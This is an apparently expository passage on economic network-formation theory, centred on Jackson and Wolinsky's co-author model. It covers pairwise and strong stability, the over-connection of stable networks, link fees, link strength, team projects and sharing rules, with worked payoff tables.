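The first link lowers the pair member's payoff because it halves the synergy with the old partner, which outweighs the gain from the new one. Each later link does less harm, because less of that synergy is left to lose, and adds another quarter of a unit of time. The pair member would therefore turn down any one of these projects but would like to have all four. The same is true in every stable network with more than one clique, because a member of a clique of n who links to all m members of a larger clique gets 3 + 2/(n + m − 1), while nobody in a stable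 network gets more than 3.

Such a move needs the consent of all four members of the larger clique, and it would lower each member's payoff from 2.33 to 2.19. But if three accept, the fourth gets 2.19 by accepting and only 2 by refusing. The separation of the cliques in a stable network therefore depends on agents considering one new project at a time. The complete network doesn't have this weakness, since there is nobody left to add.

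Gilles and Sarangi tighten the test in another way, by requiring more of missing links. In their "strict" version of pairwise stability, agents may cut any number of links, and a link may be missing only if both agents would lose by forming it. They noted that this test and the ordinary one give different results in the co-author model. By the arguments above, members of the larger cliques in any network with two or more cliques want links with members of the smaller ones, so only the complete network is strictly stable.

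### When two agents act together

The complete network is not stable if two agents can coordinate. In a clique of m ≥ 3 agents, any two members can drop all their other projects and keep only the one they share. Each then gets 3, compared with at most 2.5 before. Neither would gain by doing this alone. An agent who drops everyone but one partner, while that partner stays fully linked, gets only 1 + 2/(m − 1), because the partner still gives only 1/(m − 1) of their time to the shared project.

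When two members of a clique of four or more withdraw to work only with each other, the remaining members gain as well. In the complete network of six agents, everyone gets 2.2. If two of them withdraw together, they get 3 each, and the other four form a clique and get 2.33 each. The resulting network of four and two is stable. Agents cannot reach it by cutting one link at a time, with each cut benefiting the person who makes it, because the first cut always lowers that person's payoff.

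Two members of the remaining clique of four could then do the same, leaving three separate pairs. Everyone would get 3, which gives the highest total that six agents can reach. But these pairs would not last, because any two agents from different pairs would gain by working together, and the network would start getting denser again.

Gilles surveys tests that allow for changes by groups, up to strong stability, which considers groups of any size. Buechel and Hellmann (2012), in *Under-connected and over-connected networks*, treat strong stability and several other stricter concepts as refinements of pairwise stability, so any network that passes must still consist of cliques whose sizes follow the square rule. In the co-author model, no network is strongly stable if there are three or more agents. Every pairwise stable network then has a clique of at least three, because at most one of its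 cliques can be a pair, and two members of the larger clique can always gain by dropping their links to everyone else. This is the general reason for Jackson and Wolinsky's remark, which the first section illustrated with the triangle, that the model has no stable network if two agents can drop several links at once.

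## Why the stable networks have too many links

Two researchers can start a project together without anyone else's consent, even though it harms their existing co-authors. Jackson and Wolinsky gave this as the reason for the excess links, writing that authors "only partly consider" the harm. The payoff formula shows which part they consider and how much they leave out.

### What a new project costs the old partners

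Suppose that agent i has n_i projects and takes on one more. Each of i's partners used to get 1/n_i of i's time and now gets 1/(n_i + 1). A partner k, who has n_k projects, therefore loses

(1 + 1/n_k) × (1/n_i − 1/(n_i + 1))

The second factor is the time that i withdraws from the project with k. Multiplying it by the first factor gives k's lost payoff, since k loses both that time and its synergy with k's own time. If i and k work only with each other, k loses 2 × 1/2 = 1, a third of k's payoff of 3. If each has ten projects, k loses only 0.01.

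When i links to a new partner j, i gives j 1/(n_i + 1) of a unit of time, all of it taken from i's old partners. Likewise, the time j gives i comes from j's old partners. The new link therefore moves time from some people to others, and the total payoff changes only through synergy.

Agent i weighs the gain from the new project against only i's own half of the lost synergy, and ignores that the existing co-author k loses the other half and some of i's time.

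We can compare what the two agents want with what is good for the group. As before, a_i is the average amount of time that i's partners give to i. If both agents already have projects, the linking condition from the previous section becomes:

- Agent i wants the link if a_i(n_j + 1) is less than n_i + 2.
- Agent j wants the link if a_j(n_i + 1) is less than n_j + 2.

For the total, only synergy matters. The new project gives i and j a synergy of 1/((n_i + 1)(n_j + 1)) each. On the old projects, i loses a_i/(n_i + 1) in synergy and i's partners together lose the same amount. Agent j and j's partners each lose a_j/(n_j + 1). Adding these up and multiplying out the fractions gives the condition for the group:

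- The total payoff rises if a_i(n_j + 1) + a_j(n_i + 1) is less than 1.

Each agent considers only one of the two terms in the sum and accepts the link if that term is within a limit of at least 3. The group benefits only if the two terms add up to less than 1. For a link between agents from two different pairs, each term is 2, so both agents want the link. But the terms add up to 4, so the group does not benefit.

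Researchers in this model therefore never turn down a project that would be good for the group, but they accept many that are bad for it. If the sum is below 1, each term is below 1 too, so both researchers want the link. They also both want a link when one of them has no projects, and such a link always raises the total.

The extra links are harmful because of synergy. Without it, a new partner would always give i some time without taking anything from i, so only the complete network would be stable. That network would be as good for the group as any other in which everyone has a link.

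### Four agents, link by link

When four agents form two pairs, A–B and C–D, each gets 3, for a total of 12, the highest possible. The network can then become complete in four steps, each adding a link that benefits both agents who form it.

| Network | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B and C link: a path | 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2 | 10.5 |
| A and D link: a ring | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
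| A and C link: a ring with one diagonal | 2.78 | 2 | 2.78 | 2 | 9.56 |
| B and D link: the complete network | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 |

In the first step, B gains 0.5 from getting half of C's time and loses 0.25 in synergy. C gains and loses the same amounts. A and D each lose 1, half of it in time and half in synergy. In total, B and C gain 0.5, while A and D lose 2.

A and D can't undo this. Cutting their remaining link would leave them with nothing, but working with each other raises each of their payoffs from 2 to 2.5. B and C then lose 0.75 each, which leaves them worse off than they were in the pairs. Each diagonal link likewise benefits the two people who form it and hurts the other two. Over the four steps, everyone forms two links, and others form the remaining two. A gains 0.78 from the two links A forms and loses 1.44 from the other two, while B gains 0.58 and loses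 1.25. Both end 0.67 below where they started.

The order in which the links form makes little difference. If A and C linked after the first step, instead of A and D, the total would fall from 10.5 to 9.83, then to 9.56 and 9.33 as in the table.

B and C might not link if they could foresee how A and D would respond, since the extra 0.25 lasts only until then. Jackson noted in 2001 that, because a link can lead to further links, far-sighted people might decline one that looks valuable. Pairwise stability assumes that people consider only a link's immediate effect.

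The first step lowers the total by far the most, in larger groups too. Suppose everyone has n projects and two agents start one together. Each of the two gains (n² + n − 1)/(n(n + 1)²), while the old partners of each lose a combined 1/n. The loss is four times the gain when everyone has one project, 1.8 times with two, and only 1.11 times with ten. In a dense network a new link still lowers the total, but only slightly.

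### How large the loss is

If N is even, each agent gets 2 + 1/(N − 1) in the complete network and 3 in separate pairs, so the complete network loses a fraction (N − 2)/(3(N − 1)) of the best total payoff. This loss is 22% for four agents and 30% for ten, and it approaches one third as N grows. For odd N the loss is a little smaller, because the best total is 3N − 1 rather than 3N.

Some stable networks do better than the complete one. In *Topologies and Price of Stability of Complex Strategic Networks with Localized Payoffs*, Vallam, Subramanian and colleagues (2012) measure the unavoidable loss by the price of stability, the ratio between the total payoffs of the best stable network and the best network of any kind. In the co-author model, a clique of m agents has a total of 2m + m/(m − 1), so a stable network gains a little from every extra clique, and most from the small ones. The best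 stable network has as many cliques as the square rule allows, with the small ones as small as possible.

| Agents | Best total | Loss in the complete network | Best stable network | Loss in the best stable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 22.2% | 4 | 22.2% |
| 6 | 18 | 26.7% | 4 + 2 | 14.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 29.6% | 8 + 2 | 22.9% |
| 22 | 66 | 31.7% | 16 + 4 + 2 | 26.7% |
| 100 | 300 | 33.0% | 94 + 4 + 2 | 31.9% |
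| 1,000 | 3,000 | 33.3% | 978 + 16 + 4 + 2 | 33.2% |

Which stable network forms matters a good deal for six agents but hardly at all for a thousand, because nearly all of the thousand are in the largest clique in any stable network. As the group grows, the price of stability falls towards 2/3, so steering a large group towards its best stable network would recover almost none of the loss.

Vallam and colleagues show that this outcome is not inevitable when people care only about their immediate neighbourhood. In their model, each person bears a cost for each link, benefits from each direct contact, and earns a bonus for connecting two people who have no link to each other. For almost all values of the costs and benefits, the price of stability is 1, so some stable network is also efficient. In the remaining cases, the price of stability is at least 1/2.

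The loss in output is much smaller than the number of extra links suggests. For a hundred agents, total output is highest with 50 links. The complete network has 4,950, 99 times as many, but its output is only a third lower.

With four or more agents, any stable network can be changed so that some agents gain and none lose. Every such network has a clique of at least four, whose members each get 2.33 or less. If that clique split into pairs, plus one triangle if its size is odd, each member would get 3 or 2.5, and agents in other cliques would be unaffected. With three agents, the stable network is a triangle, which is Pareto efficient.

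### Does a harmful externality always mean too many links?

Buechel and Hellmann asked in 2012 how far this reasoning extends to other models. They define a model as having negative externalities if a new link never benefits anyone outside the pair it connects, and positive externalities if it never harms anyone outside the pair. The co-author model has negative externalities.

They also define "over-connected" more strictly than having more links than the efficient network. A network is over-connected if cutting some of its links, without adding any, would raise the total. It is under-connected if adding links, without cutting any, would raise it. A network can be both or neither.

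Stable co-author networks are over-connected in this sense too, as Buechel and Hellmann proved for three or more agents in a 2009 working paper. Each clique contains the best possible network for its own members. Cutting the links that aren't part of that network raises the total payoff of any clique larger than a pair, and with three or more agents a stable network has at least one such clique.

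Their further claim that cutting links is enough to reach the efficient network when N is even is not always true. In a stable network with cliques of eleven and three people, cutting links can produce at best two three-person paths and four pairs, because both cliques have an odd number of members. Total utility is then 40. Seven pairs would give 42, but one pair would need a new link between the cliques.

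Stable co-author networks are also never under-connected. As shown earlier, total synergy is at most the sum of 1/n_i over all agents, and it equals that sum when all partners have the same number of links, as they do in cliques. Adding any set of links raises some n_i and lowers none, so the sum falls, and so does the total payoff.

For other models, the answer depends on more than the externality. Buechel and Hellmann proved that a stable network cannot be under-connected if three conditions hold:

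- The model has negative externalities.
- Payoffs are concave, which means that a link is worth less to an agent the more other links that agent has.
- Agents can pay each other, so that a link forms whenever the two agents gain from it on balance.

The proof adds a set of links to the stable network and tracks how each agent's payoff changes. New links between other people cannot help the agent. By concavity, the agent's own new links are worth no more together than the sum of what each would be worth alone. The total gain across all agents is therefore at most the sum of what each new link would bring the two agents it connects if it were the only link added. None of these amounts is positive, because otherwise the two agents would already have formed the link.

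The co-author model does not meet the second condition. In the previous section's network, with one clique of four and one of two, a member of the pair loses 0.125 from the first link to the larger clique and gains 0.125 from the second. The theorem therefore cannot show that stable co-author networks have enough links, and the argument about the sum of 1/n_i is needed instead.

A model of free-trade agreements by the economists Sanjeev Goyal and Sumit Joshi, which Buechel and Hellmann discuss, shows why the other conditions matter. Each country has one firm, and an agreement lets the firms of both countries sell in each other's markets. Agreements harm third countries, whose firms face more competition abroad. But suppose that nine countries all have agreements with one another and a tenth has none. The tenth country's payoff is 0.375 in suitable units. One agreement would lower it to 0.342,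 because the country's firm would share its home market and gain only a small part of a crowded foreign one. The partner would gain 0.118, so the total payoff would rise. The tenth country refuses, although agreements with all nine would raise its payoff to 0.496. The complete network has the highest total payoff, so this stable network has too few links despite the negative externalities.

A model of patent races that meets all three conditions gives a result closer to that of the co-author model. Research links speed up a firm's work, and the first firm to finish wins a patent worth 1. A firm with n_i links has an expected payoff of n_i/(ρ + D) minus a cost c for each link, where D is the sum of all firms' degrees and ρ is the rate at which firms discount later income. For four firms, with ρ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, two links give the highest total payoff, 0.94. The complete network, with six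 links, is stable and yields 0.87. A firm gains from an extra link mainly by improving its chance of beating the others, just as a researcher gains from a new partner mainly by getting time that somebody else used to get.

Morrill (2011), in *Network formation under negative degree-based externalities*, studied models in which the payoff from a link falls as the partner takes on more links. The stable and efficient networks generally differ in these models too, but they coincide if agents can pay their partners. The co-author model without synergy is of this type, since an agent's own time is always worth 1 and only the partners' degrees matter. With synergy, an agent's own degree matters as well, and a later section examines the effect of payments in that case.

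### When links help other people

In the connections model, the externalities are positive. Buechel and Hellmann proved that in such models, a network that is stable even when agents may cut several links at once is never over-connected. No set of cuts would make anyone better off, because nobody gains by cutting their own links or from cuts to links between other people. If payoffs are concave, as they are in the connections model, the result also holds for ordinary pairwise stability.

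Four people can therefore end up with too few links, the opposite of the four researchers' problem. With the same values as in the first section, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, A and D get 0.275 each on a path A–B–C–D, and B and C get 0.05 each, so everyone is better off than with no links. But B can get 0.15 by cutting the link to A, which lowers the other three people's combined payoff by 0.65. Jackson showed that the only stable network in this case is the empty one, in which everybody gets 0.

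A stable network in this model can have more links than the efficient one and still gain from another link. Jackson and Wolinsky described a stable network of sixteen people, shaped like a tetrahedron with a person at each corner and two more along each edge. They called it over-connected because it has 18 links, while the efficient network, a star, has 15. Buechel and Hellmann showed that cutting links from it could never raise the total payoff, but adding one could. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, a link between two people in the middle of opposite edges would cost each of them 0.17 more than it brought them, while the others would gain 1.61 in total. The two people therefore have no reason to form it, and the total payoff stays 1.26 lower than it would be with the link. A planner who could redesign the whole network would use fewer links, but one who could only encourage or discourage new links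 should encourage them.

Real collaboration probably has both effects, since a colleague's new project takes some of their time but may also bring in useful ideas. *A degree-distance-based connections model with negative and positive externalities* combines them in one payoff. The benefit from a contact depends on how far away that person is and how many links they have, so a new link can help third parties by shortening a path or harm them by making a contact busier. This changes some of the original results on stability and efficiency in the connections model.

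## Variants: a fee per link, variable effort and larger teams

In the 1996 model, projects require only time, researchers divide their time equally among their projects, every project has two authors, and all researchers are equally able. Changing these assumptions one at a time shows which results depend on them. A small fee per link is enough to prevent networks in which almost everyone works with almost everyone else. Letting researchers vary their effort makes much less difference.

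### A fee for each link

Jackson and Wolinsky's general payoff includes a cost c(n_i) of maintaining n_i links. The simplest choice is a fixed fee c, which both partners pay for each project to cover the meetings and paperwork it needs. An agent with at least one link then gets

u_i = 1 + (1 + 1/n_i) × Σ 1/n_j − c n_i

and an agent with no links still gets 0.

For an even number of agents, separate pairs remain the best network as long as the fee c is below 3. They have the highest total before fees, and no other network gives everyone a project with so few links. Each agent gets 3 − c. If c is above 3, no project is worth its fee.

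The fee does change which networks are stable. Suppose that everyone has d links and that some agents are not linked to each other. If two of these start a project, each gets 1/(d + 1) of the other's time. Each also loses a little synergy, because the new partner gives slightly less time than the old ones do. By the linking condition derived earlier, this loss is 1/(d(d + 1)²). Before the fee, each therefore gains

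1/(d + 1) − 1/(d(d + 1)²)

which is the same as ((d + 2)/(d + 1))² − (d + 1)/d. If c is at least this large, neither wants the project.

Cutting a link works as it does in a clique. An agent with two or more links loses 1/d of a partner's time and no synergy, and saves the fee, so the agent keeps the link if c is at most 1/d. An agent with only one link would lose the whole payoff of 3, and keeps it if c is at most 3. Together, these conditions give the range of fees for which each number of links is stable:

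| Links per agent (d) | Example | Lowest stable fee | Highest stable fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate pairs | 0.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Rings | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Several cliques of four | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| 4 | Several cliques of five | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Only the number of links each agent has matters here, so a ring of ten is stable for the same fees as two rings of five. With a fee, cliques of equal size can exist side by side, which is impossible without one. The complete network has no missing links, so only the second test applies. With three or more agents, it is stable when c is at most 1/(N − 1), which is 0.11 for ten agents and 0.01 for 101.

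The lowest stable fee for d links is just under 1/(d + 1), and the highest stable fee for d + 1 links is exactly 1/(d + 1). The ranges of stable fees for consecutive numbers of links therefore overlap only slightly when d is large, and the stable number of links is about 1/c, where c is the fee. With a fee of 0.1, agents in a stable network where everyone has the same number of links have nine or ten each, however large the group is.

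A similar limit applies when agents have different numbers of links. Suppose an agent has two or more projects and their busiest partner has n links. This partner gives the agent 1/n of their time, which is no more than the agent's other partners give on average, so the agent loses at most 1/n by dropping them. The agent will drop them if 1/n is less than c. In a stable network, then, nobody has more than 1/c links unless all their partners work only with them.

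The fee also loosens the square rule for cliques of different sizes. With a fee of 0.1, a clique of four can exist beside a clique of seven, whereas without a fee the larger clique would need at least 16 members. A member of the smaller clique would gain only 0.095 from a link to the larger one, which is less than the fee. Any fee above 0 and up to 0.5 also makes the network of a triangle and a pair stable, because without a fee a member of the pair is indifferent to a link with the triangle.

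### Stable does not mean best

Once the fee reaches 0.25, separate pairs are both efficient and stable. But worse networks may be stable too. Rings and pairs are both stable for fees between 0.278 and 0.5. With a fee of 0.3, four agents have three kinds of stable network:

| Network of four agents | Payoff of each agent after fees | Gain from one more link, before the fee | Loss from cutting one link, before the fee |
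|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 2.7 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Ring | 1.9 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Complete network | 1.43 | none missing | 0.33 |

No single change is worthwhile in any of these networks. Agents in the complete network would be almost twice as well off in pairs, but an agent who cut one link would save 0.3 and lose 0.33.

Higher fees allow other poor outcomes. Separate paths of three agents are stable for fees between 0.5 and 1. With a fee of 0.6, six agents could form two such paths, with a total payoff of 11.2, although three pairs would give 14.4. A star can also be stable. Before the fee, its central agent gains exactly 1 from each additional outer agent, so it keeps them all if the fee is at most 1. In a star of ten, two outer agents would each gain 0.69 before the fee by working together, so they don't if the fee is higher than that. With a fee of 0.8, this star has a total payoff of 7.6,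 compared with 22 for five pairs.

The star's outer agents get only 0.42 each after the fee, and they stay because an agent without projects gets 0. That assumption made no difference before. If working alone were worth 1, as in Jackson's later version of the model, the outer agents would leave, and pairs would be stable only for fees up to 2.

When the fee is above 1, the poor outcomes disappear. An agent with two or more projects gains at most 1 from the link to the partner who gives the least time, so for a fee between 1 and 3 nobody keeps more than one link. Two agents without projects would start one together, so the only stable network is separate pairs, plus one idle agent if the number of agents is odd. Among three agents, the stable network is the triangle for fees below 0.5, the path for fees between 0.5 and 1, and one pair for fees between 1 and 3. For fees from 0.5 upwards, the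 stable network is also the best one.

A small fee reduces the number of links but increases the loss of output. Agents add projects until the last one is barely worth its fee, and they pay that fee on all of them. With about 1/c links, each agent pays about 1 in fees and is left with a payoff of about 1 + c, whereas pairs would give 3 − c. In a large group with a small fee, the loss is close to two-thirds of the best total, compared with one-third without a fee. This treats the fee as effort that is used up. If the fee were a charge and the agents got the money back, the loss would again be about a third.

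Jackson and Wolinsky's general form also allows the cost of links to rise faster than their number. Suppose n links cost κn², with κ = 0.005. If everyone has the same number of links and the network is incomplete, only ten links each is stable. An eleventh link would cost 0.105 and add a benefit of 0.09, while cutting the tenth would save 0.095 and lose a benefit of 0.1.

### Links of different strengths

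Rêgo and dos Santos (2019), in *Co-authorship model with link strength*, let links have different strengths, which represent the effort that authors put into each collaboration. For an even number of authors, they found that separate pairs are still the only efficient network. The stable networks depend on whether there is a limit on strength:

- With a limit, they consist of separate cliques in which essentially all links have the maximum strength.
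- Without a limit, no network of more than two authors is stable.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two agents choose the strength of their link together, and that all agents divide their time in proportion to the strengths of their links. Each project has the same value as before, the two time shares plus their product. Three agents start in a triangle in which every link has strength 1, and then the pairs take turns to double the strength of their link:

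| Strength of A–B, A–C and B–C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each step benefits the two agents who take it and hurts the third, just as a new link does in the original model. After three steps, everyone divides their time as they did at the start and gets 2.5 again. Without a limit, A and B can start another round, and the process never ends. With a limit of 2, the process stops at the last row, which is the 1996 triangle with stronger links. Nobody wants to weaken a link there, because the partner would then give them less time.

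Allowing links of different strengths therefore doesn't prevent over-connection. A dense network could reach the highest total if each agent concentrated their time on one partner, as an earlier section showed. But each agent gains from receiving more time from every partner, and can get it only by offering a stronger link in return.

### Projects with more than two authors

The 1996 model represents a paper by three people as three separate links. Boncinelli, Muscillo and Pin (2021) point out in *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* that this gets one of the effects backwards. In the model, the link between two of the coauthors takes time away from the third, but in reality the third benefits from their work on the paper.

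Fixary and colleagues let any group of researchers have a project. Project e has an intensity x_e between 0 and some maximum, and the workload s_i of researcher i is the sum of the intensities of all of i's projects. A workload cannot exceed the researcher's budget. The payoff is

u_i = Σ x_e v_e − γ s_i − κ s_i²

where v_e is the value of project e to i per unit of intensity, and the last two terms are the cost of effort. All the coefficients may differ between researchers, and those in v_e between projects too. Fixary and colleagues study two forms of v_e:

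- In the linear congestion game, v_e = α − β × (the sum of the members' workloads). Each additional unit of work by any member lowers the project's value by the same amount.
- In the attention dilution game, which is closer to the 1996 model, v_e = α + Σ β_j/(1 + s_j) + θ/Π(1 + s_j). The sum runs over the project's members, and the last term, which divides θ by the product of all the members' values of 1 + s_j, is the synergy.

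Their stability test adapts pairwise stability. Any member alone can reduce a project's intensity, but raising it requires every member to strictly gain and have enough budget left. They prove that a stable network exists if payoffs change continuously and each member's payoff is single-peaked in the intensity of each of their projects, meaning it never falls and then rises again as intensity increases.

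The linear congestion game always meets these conditions. The attention dilution game may not, because further dilution does less harm when a researcher's attention is already more diluted. Fixary and colleagues therefore prove existence only when the cost of effort rises steeply enough. If all projects have two members and β and θ are 1, κ must be at least 5 times the number of projects open to each researcher, or 10 in a group of three. In that group, the cost of effort for each partner in a single project at full intensity would be at least 10, while the project would bring each of them 1.25 plus its intrinsic value α. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The 1996 payoff has no cost of effort, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

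The attention dilution game also changes which networks are good for the group. With two-person projects at full intensity, β and θ equal to 1, and no intrinsic value or cost of effort, each researcher gets 1.25 in separate pairs, 1.56 in a ring and 1.89 in the complete network of ten, so the densest of the three networks is best. In the 1996 model, a researcher's contributions to all projects add up to 1, however many there are. In this game they add up to s_i/(1 + s_i), which increases with workload, so a researcher with one project contributes only half as much in total as a very busy one.

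If everyone has a budget of 1, pairs at full intensity and a ring at half intensity both give each researcher a payoff of 1.25. The synergy term depends on the partners' total workloads, so concentrating on one project brings no extra benefit. The 1996 model's conclusion that pairs are best therefore does not carry over to this model.

Fixary and colleagues give no general description of the stable networks in these two games and don't compare them with the best ones, but their examples suggest that there can be many stable networks. In one example, researcher 1 can work with researcher 2, with researcher 3, or with both in a joint project, and every unit of intensity brings each participant a net gain of 1. Without budgets, the only stable outcome is to run all three projects at full intensity. With a time budget of 1 each, any division of researcher 1's full budget among the three projects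 is stable. The total payoff is 2 if researcher 1 works only on the two-person projects and 3 if researcher 1 works only on the joint one. Researchers 2 and 3 may have time to spare, but they can't expand the joint project unless researcher 1 cuts back on another, and researcher 1 gains nothing by doing so.

Some outcomes are stable only because one researcher is exactly indifferent. In another of their examples, researcher 1's benefit from a project exactly equals its cost to them, while researcher 2 gains from it. Any intensity is then stable. Fixary and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring every project to run at some tiny intensity and letting that minimum shrink to zero. A second project, which would otherwise be idle, then makes the first slightly harmful to researcher 1, who reduces it as far as possible. Only the outcome with no collaboration remains. It is the worst of the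 stable outcomes for the group, because researcher 2 loses the benefit and nobody gains.

### Teams with limited time

Boncinelli and colleagues instead give each agent a fixed number of units of time, and each project needs a set amount from each member. A list of possible projects specifies which teams can do what. An agent can join a new project only with time to spare, so joining doesn't take time from existing projects.

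Their main assumption is that joining another project always raises an agent's payoff, whatever the other projects are. An outcome is therefore stable exactly when no further project fits into the members' remaining time, because nobody wants to leave a project and any team with time for a new one would start it. If all projects have two members, any two agents can work together and everyone has time for only one project, an even number of agents will always end up in separate pairs. The 1996 conflict between stability and efficiency disappears in this case because there is no dilution. Boncinelli and colleagues explain that the harm co-authors do to each other in the 1996 model indirectly represents scarce time, and is no longer needed once the time limit is explicit.

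With more time, agents can still end up in poor outcomes. In one of their examples, four agents have two units of time each, and three pairs can work together: the first and second agents, the second and third, and the third and fourth. Each pair can do up to two projects, each of which takes one unit from both members. There are three kinds of stable outcome:

| Projects of agents 1 and 2 | Projects of agents 2 and 3 | Projects of agents 3 and 4 | Total |
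|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the two agents in the middle work only with each other, the other two have nobody to work with. Boncinelli and colleagues ask what happens in the long run if projects occasionally collapse by accident. One collapse is enough to let the group move from either of the last two outcomes to a different stable one, but leaving the first takes two, because agents 2 and 3 must both have free time before they can work together. If collapses are very rare, the group therefore spends almost all its time in the first outcome. They also prove the general result that the outcomes with the most projects prevail in the long run.

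Boncinelli and colleagues show that outcomes with the most projects are Pareto efficient if every project adds the same amount to the total payoff. Otherwise, many quick projects may prevail in the long run over a few long ones that would have produced more.

Their main application is a model of publishing. Authors benefit from having a paper published and from having a good idea, and agent i's payoff is

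u_i = Σ ( U × P_pub + (V/size) × P_good )

The sum runs over i's papers, and "size" is the number of authors. P_pub is the paper's chance of publication, which equals its share of the total appeal of all papers. P_good is its chance of containing a good idea, and U and V are the values of these two outcomes. Each co-author gets full credit for a publication, but the co-authors split the benefit of a good idea. A new paper lowers every other paper's chance of publication, so it harms people who have no connection with its authors.

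Suppose four researchers work in two pairs, and all papers have equal appeal. Each researcher has a 1/2 chance of being published. If one member of each pair writes a further paper together, their chances rise to 2/3 and those of their old partners fall to 1/3. The chances add up to 2 before and after, so the competition for publication only moves credit between researchers. The new paper still adds V × P_good to the total, so the group gains. Boncinelli and colleagues suggest that authors who ignore the harm to others may write too many papers. With this simple payoff, though, a further paper lowers the total only if its team is smaller than the average one by enough to outweigh the expected value of its idea. A more serious source of waste is that researchers may spend their time on poor projects, since any outcome that leaves no time for a further project is stable.

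Planning in groups doesn't always help either. If each project takes one unit of time from each member and is worth the same to everyone, no group of agents can improve on a stable outcome for all its members. To gain, each of them would have to join more projects, so each must already have spare time. They could then have started one of the new projects without giving anything up, so the outcome would not have been stable. But in the 1996 model, two members of a large clique can always gain if they both drop all their other co-authors.

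### Researchers with different skills

In Anderson's model, which an earlier section introduced, each agent recruits people with the skills missing for the agent's own problem, and the team splits a prize of 1 equally. An agent's payoff is therefore

u_i = 1/(size of the team on i's own problem) + Σ 1/(size of each other team that i helps)

In the main text of Anderson's paper, the divisor is the number of helpers, but in the proof it also includes the problem's owner, as it must for the shares to add up to 1.

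Each agent does best by recruiting the smallest set of people who together have all the missing skills. Anderson proves that every network in which all agents do this is both pairwise stable and efficient. The proof rests on three observations:

- A helper never leaves, because that would mean giving up a share.
- The owner never drops a helper, because the problem would then go unsolved.
- The owner never adds a helper, because the prize would then have to be divided among more people.

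Every problem gets solved, so the total payoff is N, the highest possible.

The owner can refuse an unnecessary helper, and has reason to, because the helper would reduce the owner's own share. In the 1996 model, by contrast, much of the loss from taking on another partner falls on the agent's existing partners.

The theorem allows some stable networks to be inefficient. In the earlier example, three agents have one skill each and their problems need all three. If no one is linked, the total payoff is 0. Adding one link brings together only two skills and solves nothing, so nobody gains and the empty network is pairwise stable. With two links per problem, everyone could have a payoff of 1. Agents who consider one link at a time can therefore end up with too few links in this model.

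Anderson's networks also have a more realistic spread of degrees than cliques, in which everyone has the same degree. Suppose a problem needs three skills, everyone has one or two of them, and all six combinations are equally common. People with two skills receive on average 5/3 requests for help, and people with one skill receive 1/3. The gap widens as problems need more skills. If a problem needs ten skills and each person has each skill with probability 1/2, someone with five skills receives on average 0.24 requests and someone with all ten receives 58.

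The person with all ten skills gets half the value of each of those 58 problems, plus 1 for their own, for a total of about 30. This is possible because the model doesn't limit anyone's time. Under the 1996 rule, the same person would give each partner less than 2% of their time. The efficiency result therefore fits best where the scarce resource is a skill that takes little time to apply, such as knowing which statistical test to use.

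## Sharing output and paying partners

In the co-author model, researchers keep whatever their own projects yield. When B starts a project with C, B does not bear the resulting loss to B's old partner A. In the second half of their 1996 paper, Jackson and Wolinsky asked whether dividing the output differently could make efficient networks stable. They proved that no rule with two modest properties can do this for every kind of network. In the co-author model, however, the efficient pairs become stable if each component shares its output equally.

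### The impossibility theorem

A value function gives the total output of every possible network, and an allocation rule divides that output among the agents. The rule may describe what happens anyway, or somebody may impose it through taxes, subsidies and other transfers, as Jackson noted in his 2003 survey. Jackson and Wolinsky considered rules with two properties:

- Anonymity: an agent's share depends on the agent's position and on what the networks produce, but not on who the agent is.
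- Component balance: the members of each component share its whole output among themselves. This applies only when a component's output does not depend on how everyone else is linked, as in the co-author model.

In 2001, Jackson gave a practical reason for component balance. If a component received less than it produced, its members could all do better by breaking away. The original co-author payoffs have both properties.

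Jackson and Wolinsky proved that, with three or more agents, no anonymous, component-balanced rule makes at least one efficient network pairwise stable for every value function. Their proof uses one example. Suppose three agents produce 1 with one link, 1 + ε with two links and 1 with three, for some small positive ε. The path A–B–C is then efficient.

- The two members of a pair have identical positions, so each gets 1/2. For the same reason, each agent in the triangle gets 1/3.
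- B can cut a link and become a member of a pair, so the path is stable only if B gets at least 1/2.
- A and C split the rest equally, so each gets at most 1/4 + ε/2.
- If ε is less than 1/6, this is less than 1/3, so A and C link and form the triangle.

With ε = 0.1, B needs 0.5 to keep both links, and A and C need 1/3 each to remain unlinked. These shares total about 1.17, but the path produces only 1.1. The example also works for larger groups if networks that include anyone besides A, B and C produce nothing.

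Giving up anonymity makes it somewhat easier to keep an efficient network stable. Jackson reports that the economists Dutta and Mutuswami constructed a component-balanced rule that makes some efficient network stable whenever every network with at least one link has positive output. Their rule treats agents equally in that network but may treat them unequally in others, which discourages them from changing their links. Jackson also proved that an anonymous, component-balanced rule can make an efficient network stable if some efficient network gives everyone in it at least two links and output depends only on the network's shape.

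### Equal shares within each component

The theorem shows that no single sharing rule works for every value function, but a rule may still work for a particular one. Suppose that each component in the co-author model splits its output equally among its members. In two separate pairs, A–B and C–D, everyone gets 3. If B and C link, the four form a path with a total output of 10.5, and each gets 2.625. B and C refuse the link because they would now share the harm it does to A and D.

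Jackson and Wolinsky worked out exactly when an efficient network is stable under this rule. Adding or cutting most links doesn't change who belongs to a component, so each member's share rises or falls with the component's total, which is already as high as possible. Merging two components of an efficient network could not raise the share in both, because the merged total would be no higher than the two separate totals combined.

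The remaining links are critical, meaning that removing one splits a component or leaves an agent with no links. An agent might cut a critical link to end up in a smaller group with higher output per member. The efficient network is stable if and only if, for every critical link, output per member in the whole component is at least as high as it would be in either part if the link were cut.

An example in Jackson's 2001 paper fails this test. A ring of three agents produces 6, and a ring of four produces 20. A link between the rings raises the total from 26 to 28, but each member of the ring of four then gets 4 instead of 5, so the member with that link cuts it. Separate pairs pass the test because an agent who cuts their only link gets nothing.

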